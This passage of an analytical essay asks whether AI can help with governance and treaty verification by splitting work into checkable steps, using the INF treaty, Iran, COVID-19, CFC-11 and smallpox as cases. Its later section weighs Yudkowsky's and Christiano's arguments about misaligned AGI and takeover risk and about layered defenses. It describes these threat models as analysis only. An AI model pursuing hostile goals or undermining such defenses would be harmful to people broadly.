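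The order of the steps matters too, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026). Suppose AI can do five of ten steps. If the five are consecutive, a person can hand over the work once and check one result. If they alternate with steps that need a person, that person has to hand over work five times and check up to five results. Policy analysis looks more like the second case, because even small choices, such as the list of themes, involve value judgments.

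Weak links also favor attackers, who may need only one of a defender's steps to go wrong. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since breaking one link can be enough to do great damage.

### Why the hard steps might be the decisive ones

There is good reason to expect the hard steps to fail more often, partly because people obstruct a step when they have something to lose from it. A state that is hiding missiles will limit what inspectors see, which makes the inspectors' work harder to check and also makes the outcome of the dispute depend on it. Even honest states hold back to protect their secrets. According to an article in War on the Rocks about possible US-Chinese monitoring of AI, each extra assurance may reveal valuable secrets, but protecting them leaves doubt. If all sides wanted the same thing,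 they would probably have settled the matter already.

Authority is another reason the parts that resist splitting matter most. Reading, sequencing and counting change only what people know. Changing anything else takes an action such as spending money, closing a factory or threatening a neighboring country. Only a few people have the right to do these things, and a coordinator can't get around them by hiring more workers.

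Checking also concentrates failure in the steps that nobody can check. Suppose each of ten steps goes wrong 10 percent of the time. If checks on nine of them catch 90 percent of errors, those nine each go wrong only 1 percent of the time. The tenth step has no check and stays at 10 percent, so its share of all errors rises from a tenth to more than half. So where decomposition succeeds, the parts that resist splitting tend to become the ones that matter most, as the critics claim.

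### Why they might only look decisive

In the same calculation, checking nine of the ten steps raises the task's success rate from about 35 percent to 82 percent. But most of the remaining failures then come from the tenth step, so someone who studies those failures may wrongly conclude that the other nine never mattered.

Once machines do a step reliably, people tend to forget how important it was. A network of seismic stations now routinely detects underground explosions, but in the early 1960s the difficulty of detecting them was one of the main obstacles to a test ban. Seismologists couldn't reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake, and the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections would make up for that. Their 1963 treaty didn't ban underground tests, and both countries carried out hundreds more. Better seismometers might have changed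 that outcome a great deal.

Studying what happened after a successful detection is also a biased way to test the claim, because it leaves out every case in which detection failed. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program for almost two decades after signing the treaty that banned it. Western governments were suspicious but learned how large the program was only after one of its scientists defected in 1989. Poor detection was a serious weakness in that case.

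The definition of the remainder adds to the illusion. If someone finds a way to split off a decisive step, it no longer counts as part of the remainder, and the remaining steps again look like the decisive ones. To test the claim fairly, someone would have to rate how hard each step is to check before learning how the case turned out. Nobody seems to have done this for governance work.

### After detection, what?

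Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, asked "After detection, what?" in a 1961 article, before most modern arms treaties existed. He had argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection won't deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains from cheating.

His argument fits in one line. Let d be the chance of detection, G the gain from cheating unnoticed and L the loss if the cheating comes to light. Cheating pays on average if

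(1 − d) · G > d · L.

If the injured country only restores the military balance that existed before the treaty, the cheater is no worse off than if it had never signed. L is then zero, and the cheater expects to gain even if inspectors detect cheating 99 percent of the time. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The detection rate needed to deter cheating falls as L grows, from above 50 percent when L equals G to above 10 percent when L is nine times G.

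The formula only partly supports the critics. It multiplies detection by response, as in the O-ring theory, so a punishment deters nobody if d is zero. But Iklé expected response to be weaker than detection, since punishing a cheater costs the injured country money and may start an arms race. He also thought people around the world would quickly forget the violation.

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, examined how this had held up after forty years. Governments had built many more tools for responding, including treaty commissions and shared sanctions, and a US negotiator credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to a nuclear agreement in the 1990s. But countries rarely wanted to take on the burden of enforcement when they weren't threatened themselves. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's violations, and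 East Asian states in Iraq's. The success with North Korea didn't last, since the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### A missile, a stockpile and a virus

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, the 9M729, in a way that would have fooled anyone who checked each test separately. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* explains that the treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and short-range tests from a mobile ground launcher. Russia did both with the same missile. Each kind of test looked legal, but together they let Russia develop a long-range missile for a mobile ground launcher.

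US analysts connected the tests, so detection worked despite the disguise, but the response was slow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and made a public accusation in 2014. Russia apparently deployed the missile in December 2016. Two meetings of the treaty's commission did not resolve the dispute, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

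Russia denied throughout that the missile could fly far enough to break the treaty, and made its own accusations about American launchers in Romania. In 2019 it offered to display the missile if the United States would demonstrate that those launchers couldn't fire banned missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the 9M729. A display on the ground wouldn't have shown the missile's range. This is good evidence for the critics. Detecting the missile a year earlier might have helped, but it is hard to see how more certainty among American analysts would have brought Russia back into compliance.

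Iran is a more complicated case. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Inspectors then lost access to the main sites. In November 2025, the agency's board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand that Iran account for the material, which would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, according to Radio Farda's Persian-language report. A year later the inspectors still hadn't returned to those sites. By then the board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, and the agency couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted some of the material.

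Measuring the stockpile was a checkable subtask, and inspectors had done it well. Decisions about war and cooperation, which no inspector made, then made it impossible. The O-ring model treats the steps as independent, so it misses how these decisions, which belong to the work that resists splitting, could stop an easy step from being done.

Many governments received nearly the same warning about COVID-19 at the same time. Health authorities in Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on December 31, 2019, and scientists published the virus's genome on January 11. Taiwan began screening passengers from Wuhan on the day of the first report. The World Health Organization's emergency committee met on January 22 and 23 but couldn't agree on whether to declare an international emergency, and the organization declared one on January 30. Most Western European governments waited until March to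 impose national restrictions. By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed seven people in Taiwan and more than 70,000 in the United Kingdom.

Those numbers exaggerate the effect of the decisions, because Taiwan is an island that had prepared for years after the 2003 SARS outbreak, while travelers brought the virus into Britain many times before anyone noticed. Checking a test kit is an easy, narrow technical task, but that also went badly wrong in the United States. Many laboratories couldn't use the CDC's first kits because one component was faulty, and the country lost about three weeks of testing. Even so, the different responses to one public warning show how much can depend on the steps after detection.

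### Two problems that people found and fixed

Governments agreed under the Montreal Protocol to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, a US government scientist, and his colleagues reported that emissions had risen by about 25 percent since 2012. Investigators found Chinese factories that were using the gas to make insulating foam. A year later, Matthew Rigby and other researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and shut down illegal production. By 2019, emissions from the region had fallen to about their level before the increase.

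Noticing the problem took more than five years, and fixing most of it took one or two. Detection was both the slow step and the checkable one, and a few more measuring stations in the right places would probably have led to an earlier response. This contradicts the stronger claim, though the conditions were favorable. The factories could use other chemicals and belonged to small private companies. Beijing could close them without giving up anything it wanted, and scientists outside China could check that emissions fell.

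Smallpox is a better counterexample because the outbreak response was itself split into narrow tasks. The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the people in every affected country. In late 1966, the American doctor William Foege had too little vaccine for that in eastern Nigeria, so his team looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them. Other countries later adopted the method. Workers went from house to house with a picture of the rash and asked whether anyone had seen it. When they found a case, a team isolated the patient and vaccinated the patient's contacts. Supervisors sent other workers to revisit some of the houses. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

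A worker in the smallpox eradication campaign needed little training and no view of the whole campaign. This was possible because nearly everyone who could spread smallpox had a visible rash, and the vaccine worked even a few days after exposure. Neither was true of COVID-19. Some parts of smallpox eradication were harder to split into tasks. The United States and the Soviet Union had to cooperate during the Cold War, and vaccinators in South Asia sometimes used force on people who refused. But a supervisor could assign and check most of the work.

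Five cases are too few to establish how often the critics are right, particularly when the people who choose them know how they ended. In these cases, the outcome depended on the parts that resist splitting mainly when the party that had to act stood to lose by acting, which suggests that this is a better predictor than whether a step is easy to split. In the INF dispute, the government that had to change course wanted to keep its missile. Iran had reasons to keep the inspectors out. The Chinese government had no comparable reason to protect a few foam factories.

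COVID-19 doesn't fit neatly, because no government wanted an epidemic. Officials had to weigh immediate, certain harm against a later, uncertain benefit, and nobody could tell them the right answer. Their choice was closer to the wicked problems of policy analysis than to cheating.

### Can safe systems do enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that no weak act can be pivotal is the most demanding version of the critics' case. He assumes that an AGI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, and that several more groups will be able to build one within a couple of years of the first. If the first group holds back, it only delays the disaster, so somebody has to stop all the others. Yudkowsky thinks this takes a system powerful enough to work out things that people can't, because otherwise people could do it already. He also thinks such a system isn't safe just because its operators want it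 to do one job.

He also doubts that developers can keep a powerful system narrow. Methods that solve the problems people care about will usually solve others too, just as a program that can drive red cars can drive blue ones. A system for reading satellite photographs may be safe, but he would say it won't stop the next laboratory from building a dangerous system.

Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that no single act needs to be decisive. AI systems with the right goals could speed up safety research and give convincing demonstrations of the danger. They could also use up easy opportunities that a hostile system would otherwise exploit to grow, presumably in part by repairing software flaws. He expects early powerful systems to train on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine their skills in large projects, which is close to decomposition. He also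 expects checking ideas to be much easier than producing them, as it is in most research. He mostly states these views without detailed arguments.

Several modest defenses can together stop most attacks. Suppose there are five, each of which stops half of all attacks, and an attack succeeds only if it gets past all of them. If they fail independently, only one attack in 32 succeeds, or about 3 percent. This is the reverse of the O-ring model, in which every part has to work. The steps within one defense do all have to work, but if the defenses are separate, any one of them can stop the attack.

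The result is fragile, though. If some shared weakness lets one attack in ten past every defense, about 13 percent of attacks succeed. Even at 3 percent, the chance that at least one of 20 attacks succeeds is 47 percent. Yudkowsky's point about delay still holds, because modest defenses don't stop people from trying again. Such defenses help most if something else will end the danger, which is why Christiano's list begins with safety research.

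Christiano's reply is convincing against the idea that safety must come from one dramatic act by one system, but less convincing as a reason to expect that the modest defenses will be used. He agrees with Yudkowsky that persuading everyone not to build dangerous AI is a difficult political problem. In 2019 he put the chance that humanity would rise to such a challenge at 50 percent, and he says that COVID-19 lowered his confidence.

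Both come close to Iklé's question. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an international halt to the largest training runs, which governments could order without any AI. Narrow systems might make such an agreement easier to monitor, but governments would still have to want it, and monitoring can't make them want it.

### Leaving the rest to people

Two kinds of work resist splitting, and the case for leaving them to people differs. Some of the work is too hard for current AI systems to do reliably, such as guessing where a clever government would hide a launcher. Having to leave that work to people is a defect, and analysts should be glad to hand it over once a system is shown to do it better. The rest consists of choices, such as how much risk of war to accept to enforce a treaty. A more capable system could inform these choices, but the people who live with the results have a claim to making them.

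Governments already separate analysis from decisions on purpose. Coats explained that US intelligence agencies analyze what a foreign state is doing, while policy officials decide whether it has broken a treaty. If the officials choose badly, voters can remove the president who appointed them, but nobody can hold an image-recognition system responsible in that way. On this view, the purpose of splitting the work is to leave such decisions to people while machines do the work that leads up to them.

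This works only if people are fast enough. If a harm doubles every D days and officials take T days to decide, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) in that time. For an outbreak that doubles every four days, a two-day decision allows growth of about 40 percent, which may be acceptable. The Slammer worm, a program that spread between computers in January 2003, at first doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds. It reached about 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, too quickly for any meeting to help. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, so the decisions that mattered were those of the thousands of administrators who had put off installing it.

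When events are that fast, people have to approve the response in advance, as Drexler proposed. That is dangerous when nobody can undo the response. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have used far more than five. He was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. An automatic rule to retaliate would have held back only if someone had thought of that reason beforehand. But Petrov's good judgment doesn't show that another officer would have done as well.

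Slow disputes may be a bigger problem than fast attacks, because it is harder to write rules for them in advance. The INF dispute lasted eleven years from the first suspicions to the end of the treaty. Faster analysis would have shortened it very little, because most of that time went to denials, meetings and waiting. Christiano thinks AI could go from having large effects to changing the world unrecognizably within years, possibly months. If he is right, a similar dispute over AI could still be going on when the question no longer matters.

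Almost all measurements of AI in this kind of work cover the steps that split easily, such as finding flaws or sorting articles. Governments could at least measure how long they take to respond to a warning. A health ministry, for example, could send its officials a realistic warning as an unannounced exercise and time their choice of a response. If they take two weeks, buying a detector that saves another hour won't help much.
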